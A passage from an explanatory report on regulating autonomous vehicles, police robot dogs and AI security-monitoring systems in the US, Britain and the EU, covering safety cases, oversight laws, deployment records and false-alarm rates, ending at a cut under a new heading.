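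AutoGuide also reports Tesla's claim of no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation used a national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match that rate takes about 3.9 million miles without an injury, so Tesla's record is respectable but falls a little short. Cybercabs had carried the public for only six weeks of that period, so Model Ys must have covered most of the distance. Tesla also excluded miles driven with safety monitors and by test cars, and slow streets produce fewer serious injuries anyway.

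### Safety cases and the bill in Congress

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Unlike a mileage total, it starts from the hazards, such as a closed lane for a robotaxi on a motorway. The company might claim that its cars enter closed lanes in fewer than one in a thousand encounters. It would then have to explain how the car detects a closure, what it does when the cones are missing or the map is out of date, and why its tests resemble real road works. It would also say which later findings would disprove the claim. A reviewer can challenge any step of this argument, but has little to examine in a statement that the fleet has driven 100 million miles.

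Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A safety case is therefore useful only if its reviewer is willing to reject it.

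The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would require manufacturers of automated driving systems to develop safety cases and make them available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reports that, under the draft, manufacturers would certify the safety cases themselves. The bill would be an improvement because NHTSA could examine a company's reasoning after a crash, but no one outside the company would be responsible for accepting or rejecting that reasoning before launch.

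Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, testified that the draft bill would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. He also objected that companies could report less about crashes than NHTSA already requires and could hide the details. A subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether the full committee would reach agreement. By then, federal rules for driverless lorries had advanced further, in a separate transport bill that another committee had approved by 62 votes to 2.

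### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, after a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform. Under the Act, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it passes the self-driving test, which has two main parts. Its maker must intend it to travel without a person controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. It must also be able to do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances that the authorisation covers.

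"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which ministers must set out in a statement of safety principles. The Act requires them to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the human average, which includes drunk drivers and the five human drivers in Austin who passed the same stopped school bus that a Waymo did.

The phrase still leaves room for dispute. If ministers apply it to a car's overall crash rate, good driving in ordinary traffic could hide a failure at motorway closures, as Waymo's did. If they apply it to every manoeuvre, hardly any car would pass, since careful people make mistakes too. The legal part of the test helps, because the car must also have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A company could not offset thousands of illegal passes with a low injury rate, unless ministers decided the risk was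 acceptable.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must keep its driving up to the required standard for as long as it is in use. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. The government can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

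The Act distinguishes between self-driving cars that may need a person to take over and those that do not. In the first kind, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the car reaches the limits of what it can do, it issues a transition demand, which gives the user a set time to take over. The immunity ends when that time runs out.

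This reverses what happened in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the safety driver but nobody at Uber. A user-in-charge who is watching a film has done nothing wrong, and if the car fails to notice a hazard and never asks for help, the company is responsible. But the handover could create a new moral crumple zone. A person who has been absorbed in a film for an hour may need longer to understand a motorway junction than a confident engineer allows, so the length of the transition period will probably matter more to users than anything else in the Act.

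Under the British scheme, a car that can travel with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. The operator takes on duties that would otherwise fall to no one, such as overseeing the journey and dealing with a breakdown. It would have been responsible for the overloading of staff during San Francisco's power cut. The private Cybercabs that Tesla plans to sell would be hard to fit into this scheme, because buying the car would not make its owner a licensed operator.

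The Act also creates inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to find out what went wrong and prevent a repetition, not to assign blame. They have legal powers to obtain evidence. They are most useful when a prosecution focuses on one person and does not address the causes within the company's organisation, as happened in Tempe.

A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it has to provide. Senior managers can be personally liable. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence leads to a death or serious injury. Cruise filed written reports that did not mention that its car had dragged a woman, which is the kind of conduct these offences address. Its briefings would not automatically have been an offence, since a prosecutor would have had to show that the company withheld information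 it had a duty to provide. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an unauthorised car can drive itself, so "Full Self-Driving" would be a risky name for a system that drivers have to watch.

### British pilots before the full scheme

The Act has passed, but its authorisation scheme is not yet in operation. Ministers must make detailed regulations and put the statement of safety principles before Parliament before they can authorise a car. The government asked for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025. A wider call for evidence, on authorisation, operator licensing, penalties and investigations, ran from December 2025 to March 2026. Until the scheme starts, there is no user-in-charge with immunity and no authorised self-driving entity to hold responsible.

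Companies can already test on British roads with a safety driver ready to take over. In June 2025 the government decided to bring forward a separate part of the Act, on permits for automated passenger services, with a target of spring 2026. This would allow taxi and bus services to run sooner with nobody at the wheel. A taxi pilot needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The government must also consult the emergency services, whose counterparts in San Francisco had complained that California overrode them.

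These permits let a company carry passengers in a trial vehicle before anyone has authorised it as self-driving. Britain therefore also allows for learning on the road. How much a pilot shows about safety will depend on whether the government treats the results as evidence for authorisation or only as proof that customers like the service.

### Germany, the EU and the UN

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021. The federal vehicle authority approves the vehicle, and the state authorities approve where it may run. A qualified technical supervisor, usually working remotely, must be able to switch the system off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously, so the role has the same limits as Waymo's remote assistance.

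The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. An approval authority examines the maker's safety management and tests the vehicle before sale, and the maker must report on the vehicle's performance afterwards. Each country still decides where such vehicles may drive. The EU also limits registrations to 1,500 a year for each model. According to Soha, that limit was still in force in November 2026, when Tesla announced plans to build a million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029. The cap restricts how many people an undetected fault can affect, though it does not show that a car is safe.

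UN Regulation 157 already covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and since 2023 it has allowed them at up to 130 km/h. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on draft rules for automated driving systems generally and sent them to its parent forum for a vote that June. The draft combines a safety case with company audits, tests and monitoring in service. It includes one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for those, such as the United States, that rely on self-certification. Countries would therefore still disagree over who should do the checking even if they all adopted the same technical requirements.

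### Self-certification or approval before launch

Self-certification lets companies move faster. Zoox received its exemption about eleven months after applying and around four years after first certifying its vehicle, while Tesla chose its own launch date. If driverless cars are safer than people, each month of delay allows some injuries that the cars would have prevented. The number depends on how much driving is delayed. At Tesla's rate of about 330,000 driverless miles a month, a six-month delay would hold up about 2 million miles. If its cars prevented 80% of injuries, which nobody has shown, then at RAND's national injury rate the delay would lead to about one extra injury.

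But a delay at the start could also push back everything that follows. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. By the same calculation, losing six months of a fleet that size would mean roughly 64 more injuries, and losing six months of a national fleet would mean far more. Prior authorisation therefore leads to few extra injuries if it delays only the first few hundred cars, but many more if it delays the mature fleet by the same amount.

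Supporters of self-certification can also argue that use reveals things testing doesn't. No reviewer could demand enough miles before launch to establish a fleet's death rate, and engineers will not think of every odd situation in advance. When a fault appears, the company can often correct every car within weeks, and the regulator can order a recall. Approval also doesn't guarantee a competent check. American aviation authorities certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the assessment to Boeing, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

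Relying on recalls means that somebody has to encounter the fault first, often a pedestrian or road worker who never chose to take part. The regulator then has to find out about it, usually from the company that made the car. A company seeking permission to launch has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions. After launch, it may mark its answers confidential, and the regulator has to decide whether to disrupt a service that people already use.

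Many of the failures described so far were also foreseeable. Companies knew their cars would meet school buses, pedestrians crossing mid-block and closed lanes, and could have staged those encounters first. This is a reason for some form of prior authorisation, provided the reviewer concentrates on known hazards and doesn't demand statistical proof that nobody can supply. The reviewer can then allow for the remaining uncertainty by limiting the number of cars and where they go, and relax those limits as evidence accumulates.

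Evidence that reviewers catch faults that companies miss would settle the matter. A regulator could give independent engineers the test files for past software releases, including some that later led to recalls, without telling them which ones those were. If the engineers picked out the bad releases while clearing most of the good ones, approval would be worth a substantial delay. If they did little better than chance, approval would mostly add paperwork, and the effort would be better spent on faster reporting and automatic access to crash data.

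Results from the road would help too, once Britain has authorised some cars. The best comparison would use the same company's vehicles in Britain and America and count how often they failed per encounter with particular hazards in their first year. It would also measure how long each regulator took to learn of a fault and stop it. Crash rates alone would mislead, since British roads are already much safer than American ones. Regulators would also need to record how many months approval took and whether companies used that time to fix anything.

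## Police robot dogs in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco

A police robot dog has far less authority of its own than a driverless taxi. In most police work, a nearby officer steers it with a tablet, so there is little doubt about who is making the decisions. The authority that police gain by having the robot often matters more. They can use it to search someone's bedroom without entering, and a policy that San Francisco briefly approved in 2022 would have let the city's police use a robot to kill someone from a safe distance.

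The public record on these robots consists mainly of a few audits, police departments' reports on themselves and news stories.

### What the robot does and what its operator does

A four-legged robot has to balance itself because no operator could control each leg separately and fast enough. Sensors measure the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body, and software adjusts the motors many times a second. The operator uses a joystick to choose a direction and speed, and the software calculates where the robot should put its feet. The robot uses cameras to map the ground, which helps it climb stairs and avoid obstacles.

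Boston Dynamics designed Spot, which weighs about 70 pounds, to run either by remote control or autonomously, according to Undark (2023). With a feature called Autowalk, an operator drives the robot along a route once, and it can then repeat the route by matching its camera images to the map it recorded. This suits a factory that needs the same gauges read every day, but it is little help in a flat the robot has never visited.

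In a police operation, the operator chooses where the robot goes, interprets the pictures it sends back and talks to people through its loudspeaker. According to a 2025 Bloomberg article reproduced by HuffPost Greece, Spot can inspect equipment autonomously but depends on its operator for decisions. An optional arm can open doors semi-autonomously, meaning the operator picks the door and the software manages the movement.

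Spot can fail even at walking. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) presents an audit that collects the warnings in Boston Dynamics' manuals. Spot may fall on stairs or slippery floors, or if it loses its signal. It can hit people even when its obstacle detection is on. The company tells users to keep everyone at least two metres away and lists broken bones, amputated fingers and death among the risks.

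### New York

The New York Police Department (NYPD) leased a Spot robot dog in September 2020, named it Digidog and used it three times in 2021. Some residents saw it as a symbol of aggressive policing in poor neighbourhoods, and others objected to its cost or feared for civil liberties. The department ended the lease early, in April 2021, and the mayor's office called the robot "creepy, alienating".

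A new mayor, Eric Adams, brought Digidog back in April 2023. Tech Policy Press reported that he described himself as a "computer geek" who would go where others would not in order to keep the city safe. This time the department bought two robots, each with an arm and a thermal camera. It also bought a gas detector and a laser scanner that builds a 3D model of the robot's surroundings.

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 is meant to give the public a say before police start using such equipment. The NYPD must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments. For an upgrade, the department only has to publish an addendum and doesn't have to invite comments. The Act doesn't require the department to get approval, so police can go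 ahead even if every comment is hostile.

The NYPD published neither a new policy nor an addendum for the 2023 robots. It argued that its 2021 policy on "situational awareness cameras" already covered them because that policy named Digidog. The inspector general disagreed, concluding that Digidog, which can open doors and drag 55 pounds, should have had its own policy from the start. The Act does not define when two technologies are different enough to need separate policies, so the department's argument had some basis. But the camera policy did not tell residents about the arm, the gas detector or the laser scanner.

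The audit also found that the NYPD's public policy and its internal instructions did not match. Under the public policy, only the chief of department could authorise Digidog, but the operators' guide left this out. The guide also banned weapons on the robot, a rule missing from the public policy. Officials acknowledged they had no written safeguards specific to Digidog to prevent misuse. The department told the public that it knew of no health or safety issues, despite the manufacturer's warnings.

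In July 2023, the NYPD used Digidog, its Boston Dynamics Spot robot, inside a home, although the company advises against using Spot in home environments. The company cites possible interference with radio reception, which matters little during a siege. More seriously, it says Spot is suitable for places where only trained people have access. A barricaded suspect has no training and may not stay two metres away from the robot, and there may be children in the next room. Sending the robot in could still be safer than sending an officer, but the department should have assessed the risk and disclosed it.

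The inspector general can only recommend changes, and the NYPD rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations in her office's 2022 report. The department gave its tactical robots a separate policy only after the city amended the law in 2025. The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) prohibits using the robots for surveillance, routine patrol, crowd control or immobilising a suspect, and bans weapons and facial recognition. An operator must stay at the scene and keep continuous control. Officers must log who authorised each deployment, who operated the robot and why it was used.

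The new policy is looser in one respect, as it lets a supervisor in the emergency or technical unit decide whether a robot is appropriate. The earlier policy reserved that decision for the chief of department. The change is more practical in a hostage situation, but it also makes the robot easier to use. The NYPD does not seek court authorisation first because it says it uses the robots only in emergencies.

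The department also says it keeps none of the video, sound or sensor data. That protects people whose homes the robot enters, but it leaves less evidence if someone later complains about what the operator did.

### Los Angeles

In California, police need permission as well as a published policy. Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), a state law passed in 2021, classes remotely piloted ground vehicles as "military equipment", even if no army has ever used them. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) explains the procedure. A police department must get its governing body, usually an elected council, to approve a policy before it acquires such equipment or uses it in a new way. The council may approve only if it finds that:

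- no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians;
- the policy will protect the public's welfare, safety and civil rights;
- any purchase is reasonably cost effective;
- police followed the previous policy, or have corrected any breaches.

Police must then report every year on how they used the equipment, what it cost and what complaints they received. They must hold a public meeting, and the council must vote on whether to renew its approval.

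The law required the Los Angeles City Council to vote on whether the city's police department (LAPD) could accept a Spot as a gift. The council approved the gift 8 to 4 on 23 May 2023, after more than an hour of public comment against the robot. KFI AM 640 (2023) put the donation's value at $277,917. The council required quarterly reports on deployments, outcomes and problems, and kept the power to change the policy or suspend the robot's use at any time. LAPD's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2023) limits the robot to situations such as active shooters, hostage-taking, barricaded suspects, explosives, hazardous materials and searches after disasters.

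In September 2024 the council reduced the reports to two a year. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025), the police used the robot four times in the twelve months to June 2025.

| Date | Situation | What the robot did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 September 2024 | Search for further suspects after a police shooting | Checked a yard and several rooms and opened a door, but its gripper camera then failed and it could not open another | Officers finished the search with a police dog and found nobody |
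| 21 December 2024 | Man wanted for an assault with a sword, in an apartment block | Searched a neighbour's flat and picked up a possible heat source under a pile of belongings | The man came out, and police arrested him without incident |
| 11 February 2025 | Armed man in a shed | Approached the shed and kept him in view when he came out with a pistol | He fled, and police arrested him later |
| 27 March 2025 | Man with a rifle in a flat | Checked the route through the building after police had fired and arrested him | Officers completed their search |

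In all four cases, police chose the robot dog because debris, undergrowth or rough ground would have hindered an ordinary tracked robot, which supports the case for using a legged robot. However, the robot faced a suspect in only two of them. In the other two, police had fired before it arrived, so it could not have prevented the shooting.

The commission's report concludes that officers followed every procedure and that the tracking system was effective. But the LAPD's own tactical unit carried out the inspection, so it is weaker evidence than New York's audit by an outside office.

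### San Francisco and lethal force

In 2022 San Francisco debated the remote-controlled robots its police already owned, which they had bought between 2010 and 2017, mostly for bomb disposal. AB 481 required the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, to approve a policy for them. Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed banning the police from using the robots for force against any person. The police wanted to be able to attach explosives to them, and on 29 November the board voted 8 to 3 to allow this.

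*San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said a robot might carry an explosive charge to breach a building and incapacitate or disorient an armed person inside. Only three senior officers could authorise this, and only to save innocent lives. The police department classed the charge as an intermediate use of force, or higher if it seriously injured or killed someone. This classification is a poor basis for deciding beforehand whether to use the charge, because police would learn the category only after the explosion.

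Police in Dallas had set the precedent in July 2016, after Micah Johnson killed five officers and wounded nine other people. Following a standoff that lasted hours, they killed him by sending a bomb disposal robot carrying explosives into the alcove where he was hiding. Har and Lauer (2022), in *Police can now legally use killer robots and they've already deployed them*, describe it as the first time an American police department had killed a suspect with a robot. A grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

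In Dallas, officers selected the robot's target and decided to attack, so the case has little to do with autonomous weapons. The robot did change the justification for killing. An officer operating a robot from behind a wall does not have to kill in self-defence, as an officer facing a gunman might, so police have to justify the killing by the danger to other people and by good reasons for not waiting.

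Police may also misjudge what an explosive will do. In Dixmont, Maine, in 2018, they used a robot to deliver a small charge meant to knock down an outside wall, but it brought down the roof instead. The man inside was shot twice after the explosion and survived. The state later settled his lawsuit over the explosives. A former head of the National Tactical Officers Association told Har and Lauer that police often have better options than robots when they need lethal force, because bombs can harm bystanders and buildings.

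San Francisco's supervisors had to vote twice because AB 481 requires approval by ordinance. Between the votes, dozens of people protested outside City Hall. On 6 December the board reversed itself, temporarily banned lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reports the vote as unanimous, whereas the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* reports it as 8–3, with five supervisors changing sides. Both can be right, because the board voted on the ban and then on the wider equipment policy that contained it. The final ordinance passed on 13 December.

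David Chiu, who wrote AB 481, said he had not had killer robots in mind. The law still worked, because it forced the police to ask publicly for permission to use them, and the second vote gave opponents a week to organise. It may work less well elsewhere, because a campaigner who monitored the more than 500 California agencies that had to seek approval found many of their policies vague about armed robots, and some departments might assume they already had permission.

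San Francisco's police later proposed buying a Spot. The EFF, a digital rights group, noted that the plan became public because of AB 481. The annual report containing the plan came months late, after a supervisor formally demanded the information, according to 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog*. The department apparently did not buy one. Its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the same 17 ground robots the board had already approved and no plans to buy more.

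The only robots San Francisco Police Department officers used in 2025 were ThrowBots, small robots that they can toss into a building. They used them seven times. The department's slides record no public feedback at either community meeting on the report. On 30 June 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to renew the department's authority (*Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

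### How far police robot dogs have spread

By 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and police tactical teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, according to figures that Boston Dynamics gave Bloomberg. Houston had three and Las Vegas one. The Massachusetts State Police had two, which cost about $250,000 each with attachments. In September 2025, Sacramento County approved a $449,000 robot dog unit, as Abridged's *Sacramento County approves $1 million in new military equipment* (2025) reports. Immigration enforcement has since planned its own purchase.

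Police in Łódź, Poland, have a remotely controlled robot dog from a partly EU-funded programme for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. It sends live video and can relay spoken orders, according to the Greek news site Enikos. The police say it will support officers, not replace them.

Athens uses its robots more broadly. The municipal police acquired them in the summer of 2026 and sent them to patrol Lycabettus hill for fires, according to Ta Nea's *Ο νέος «τετράποδος» αστυνομικός της Αθήνας δεν τρώει, δεν κουράζεται*. Some also help search for missing people, and the city plans to use them in road safety lessons for children. It is unclear how much of the patrolling they do without an operator.

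### Whether sending a robot first makes people safer

An officer who enters a room with an armed person inside may have seconds to decide whether to shoot, while someone operating a robot from outside can wait, because losing the robot costs only money. Sending the robot first could therefore protect the suspect as well as the police. The robot can also show that a room is empty, so officers don't have to force their way in expecting a fight.

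Some recorded deployments fit this argument, including the two Los Angeles arrests. In Florida in 2022, police sent a Spot up to a man who had crashed his car while trying to kidnap his son, to see whether he was armed. In Massachusetts, another helped assess a chemical accident at a school. The benefit was even clearer when firefighters used one of New York's Digidogs at a collapsed parking garage in April 2023, because the rest of the building might have fallen on a rescuer.

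These accounts come mostly from the police or the manufacturer, who have little reason to publicise failures. They also can't show what would have happened without the robot, since most armed standoffs probably end without a shooting. None of the three cities' reports compares similar incidents with and without a robot dog, so there are no data on whether the robots reduce injuries or deaths. New York's inspector general checked whether police had obeyed the disclosure law but did not assess whether Digidog made anyone safer.

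The numbers are too small to settle the matter on their own. San Francisco reported no injuries in its seven ThrowBot deployments, but even if one deployment in three injured somebody, seven in a row without an injury would still happen about 6% of the time. Departments would need to pool several years of standoffs and record the weapons involved, how long each standoff lasted, whether police used force and who got hurt. They should also compare robot dogs with cheaper tracked robots and drones, because a robot dog may be worth its price only where there are stairs and debris.

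### Privacy, intimidation and wider use

Robots make it easier for police to look inside homes, including those of people they do not suspect of anything. In the December 2024 search in Los Angeles, the robot went through a neighbour's flat. Police had evidence that the suspect had climbed in through a window, so the search may well have been justified. But the Los Angeles Police Commission does not mention the neighbour's consent or a warrant. A reporting form could easily include questions about both.

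The objection about intimidation is harder to test, because no department measures how bystanders or suspects react. Opponents in Los Angeles, quoted by LAist, pointed to early use in public housing, apparently in New York. Police sometimes regard intimidation as useful. When a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, took his mother hostage and fired at officers, they used a Spot to corner him before sending in tear gas. "The suspect was stunned", its operator told Bloomberg. This may have been a good outcome in a dangerous situation, but using a robot to corner a man comes close to immobilising him, which New York prohibits.

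Critics also worry that police will start by using the robots in hostage situations and gradually move to ordinary work. The deployment figures show little sign of this so far. New York's inspector general counted five deployments by May 2024, including the one by the fire department, and Los Angeles recorded four in a year. Neither city reported using a robot dog on patrol.

The rules on police robot dogs have loosened more than their use has grown. New York added capabilities without disclosing them and later let less senior officers decide when to use the robots, while Los Angeles halved the number of reports. The Sacramento County sheriff's office listed organised retail theft as a "high-risk" incident for its new equipment, which also includes an armoured vehicle.

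Drones are a better warning of how quickly police use can grow. San Francisco's police reported about 1,122 drone deployments between January and August 2025, including for patrol and training. Drones are cheaper and faster than robot dogs, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that cost and inconvenience may limit the use of robot dogs as much as policy does.

Boston Dynamics bans weapons on Spot, as Mission Local notes, but a manufacturer's terms do not settle whose home police may search or when.

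### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The police in Athens and Łódź are subject to the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

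Article 14 adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes certain systems that identify people from biometric data, assess the reliability of evidence or predict whether someone will commit a crime, but it does not include robot dogs. The software that keeps a robot dog upright may count as AI under the Act's broad definition, but that alone does not make it high-risk. Article 14 therefore probably does not apply to a remotely driven robot like the one in Łódź, which sends video to an officer who interprets it.

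That would change if police connected the video to facial recognition, or to software that predicted whether the person on screen was likely to offend. AI used as a safety component in some regulated products can also be high-risk, so a robot's obstacle avoidance might conceivably qualify. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

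Article 14 would do little to resolve the disputes in New York and Los Angeles even if it applied there. It is meant to ensure that a person can control the machine, and Digidog's operator already does. The law on police searches governs whether that operator may send the robot into someone's flat without a warrant.

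## Security robots on private property

Police departments own only a few robot dogs and seldom use them, while private security companies run larger fleets every night. Undaunted, an Atlanta company, had 134 robots in the area's apartment complexes by October 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). Landlords can hire the robots by the month without a council vote.

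These robots carry no weapons and cannot arrest anyone. But their operators can order someone to leave or call armed police, so a mistake may have serious consequences for a resident who has done nothing wrong.

### Undaunted and Asylon

Undaunted's robots work alongside fixed cameras and a remote monitoring team. At 445 Cleveland, a complex of about 200 flats in south-west Atlanta, two robots replaced two or three guards who covered nights and weekends. The manager, Carlos Cabello, said the guards had been afraid to approach groups gathering in the car park. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported this in *Už i pracovníky ostrahy nahrazují roboti. V Atlantě hlídkují robotičtí psi*, citing Reuters. When the complex introduced its first robot, the operator worked from Bogotá, Colombia, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex*.

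Two of Undaunted's robots cost a landlord $3,000 a month with round-the-clock access to the monitoring centre, Urbanize Atlanta reported. *Robot guard dogs with 'Indian accents' are real* (The Blaze, 2026) later cited the company's website as listing the basic package at $3,333 with eight hours of monitoring a day. Undaunted may have changed its terms. Because the company's main safeguard is human monitoring, a landlord on the second package should know what the robots do for the other sixteen hours.

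Asylon, another security company, sells DroneDog, a Boston Dynamics Spot robot fitted with a thermal camera and image-recognition software. Asylon's staff monitor the results from a central office. Kurt George, the company's vice president, told ABC15 that the robot makes pre-programmed patrols by itself, but that a person drives it to the scene of an alert. The one ABC15 saw was guarding a construction site in Gilbert, Arizona.

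### From an alert to an arrest

At about 3.40 a.m. on 22 May 2026, someone was trying to break into cars at an apartment complex on Drew Drive in Atlanta. Undaunted's staff saw this on camera, called the police and sent out the robots, Dinner told WSB-TV. Atlanta police said their officers spoke to a robot's operator at the scene and confirmed the suspect's identity. They arrested a 15-year-old and released the teenager to a guardian.

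Software probably helps with the first step. Undaunted's launch announcement, in Robotics and Automation News (2025), said computer vision would help detect problems sooner. A resident of GE Lofts, another Atlanta complex, described a team that logs in at night and verifies the cameras' alerts (FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments*). The team then decides whether to send a robot, contact someone at the property or call the police, according to Hypepotamus' *Undaunted, A New Startup From The Atlanta Ventures Studio, Takes on Security*.

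If the team sends a robot, the operator speaks through its loudspeaker. WSB-TV (2026) broadcast footage from a different complex, where two teenagers were looking into parked cars when a robot approached with the words "This area is restricted. Move away! Get back!" The teenagers ran. Operators normally call the police only if people refuse to leave, but in the Drew Drive case they called before the robots arrived.

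Accounts of what appears to be the same arrest differ on basic points. Police mentioned one suspect, but Dinner told Urbanize Atlanta there were two and officers arrested both. Robotics and Automation News (2026), relaying a local television report, said the robots responded automatically, but Dinner told WSB-TV that people control them and that residents like the service because AI does not drive it. Jalopnik's *Robot Dogs Corner Car Break-In Suspect In Apartment Trash Compactor* said it was unclear from the company's video whether the robots were moving autonomously.

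Dinner's description is compatible with the company's use of computer vision if the software chooses what the operators look at and the operators decide how to respond. But it leaves out the software's role, which is important because an operator watching many properties will mostly see the people the software flags. The software's errors therefore determine whom the robots confront.

### Why most alarms can be false

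Security software that classifies nearly everyone correctly can still raise mostly false alarms, because intruders are rare. In a hypothetical example, a complex's cameras record 10,000 sightings of people, 5 of which are of intruders. If the software flags 95% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will raise about 100 false alarms and about 5 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
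| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruders | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
| Total | 104.7 | 9,895.3 | 10,000 |

The software raises about 105 alarms, of which about 5 are right. In general:

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the proportion of people who are intruders (the base rate), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. With *b* = 0.0005, *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, only 4.5% of the people the software flags are intruders. The seller could still truthfully advertise that the software catches 95% of intruders and clears 99% of innocent people.

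Catching every intruder would raise the share of alarms that are right only to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 32%. The base rate, meaning the proportion of people who are intruders, matters even more. If the company turned the alerts on only in a locked car park at 3 a.m., and one person in ten there was an intruder, 91% of the same software's alarms would be right. A security company can make its system much more reliable by limiting where and when it operates, as a robotaxi company does with its operational design domain.

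A human reviewer also helps a great deal. If the reviewer dismisses 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 10% of the real ones, about 5 false alarms and 4 real ones remain. That spares 95 innocent people a police call, but more than half of the remaining calls would still be mistakes. The reviewer would see about 21 false alarms for every real one, which encourages the same complacency seen in safety drivers. A storm that set off cameras across the city could overwhelm the monitoring team, as the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's.

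The harm from a false alarm depends on what action follows it. An operator can dismiss one in seconds. If the robot orders a tenant away from her own car, the order is insulting, and if someone calls the police to report a burglary in progress, a person could get hurt.

### The alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, AI gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's empty crisp packet as a gun, and the false alarm reached armed police. The student was sitting outside after football practice. Omnilert's software scans video from ordinary security cameras.

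The principal's letter to families set out much of what happened next:

1. The school's administrators received an alert about a possible weapon.
2. The school district's security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon.
3. The principal, who did not realise that the department had cancelled the alert, reported it to the police officer assigned to the school.
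4. That officer asked the local precinct for support.
5. Police arrived with guns drawn, made the student kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

The reviewers were right to cancel the Kenwood alert, but their decision did not stop the alarm because it did not reach the principal. She could act on the alert without waiting for the review, and nothing ensured that she saw the cancellation first. The failure in Austin was different because a Waymo's remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

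Omnilert said the process had functioned as intended. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended the system, because it had alerted people who could check the image. That fairly describes the first two steps, but the safety process failed because it ended with police pointing guns at a student over a crisp packet.

The immediate response did little to correct this. The school offered counselling, and members of the county council called for a review of the procedures. The most direct remedy would be to send alerts only to the reviewers and let them release the real ones. If a student did have a gun, this would delay the response, perhaps by less than a minute with a well-staffed team. If the district considered that too dangerous, it could keep alerting everyone but require whoever calls the police to check the alert's status first, and give the officers the image while they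 are on their way.

Undaunted's arrangement is better in this respect because fewer people have to pass the message on. The operator who checks the camera can also call the police and talk to the officers when they arrive. But operators still need a quick way to withdraw a call, and the police need to act on the withdrawal.

### Whether human review excuses a flawed tool

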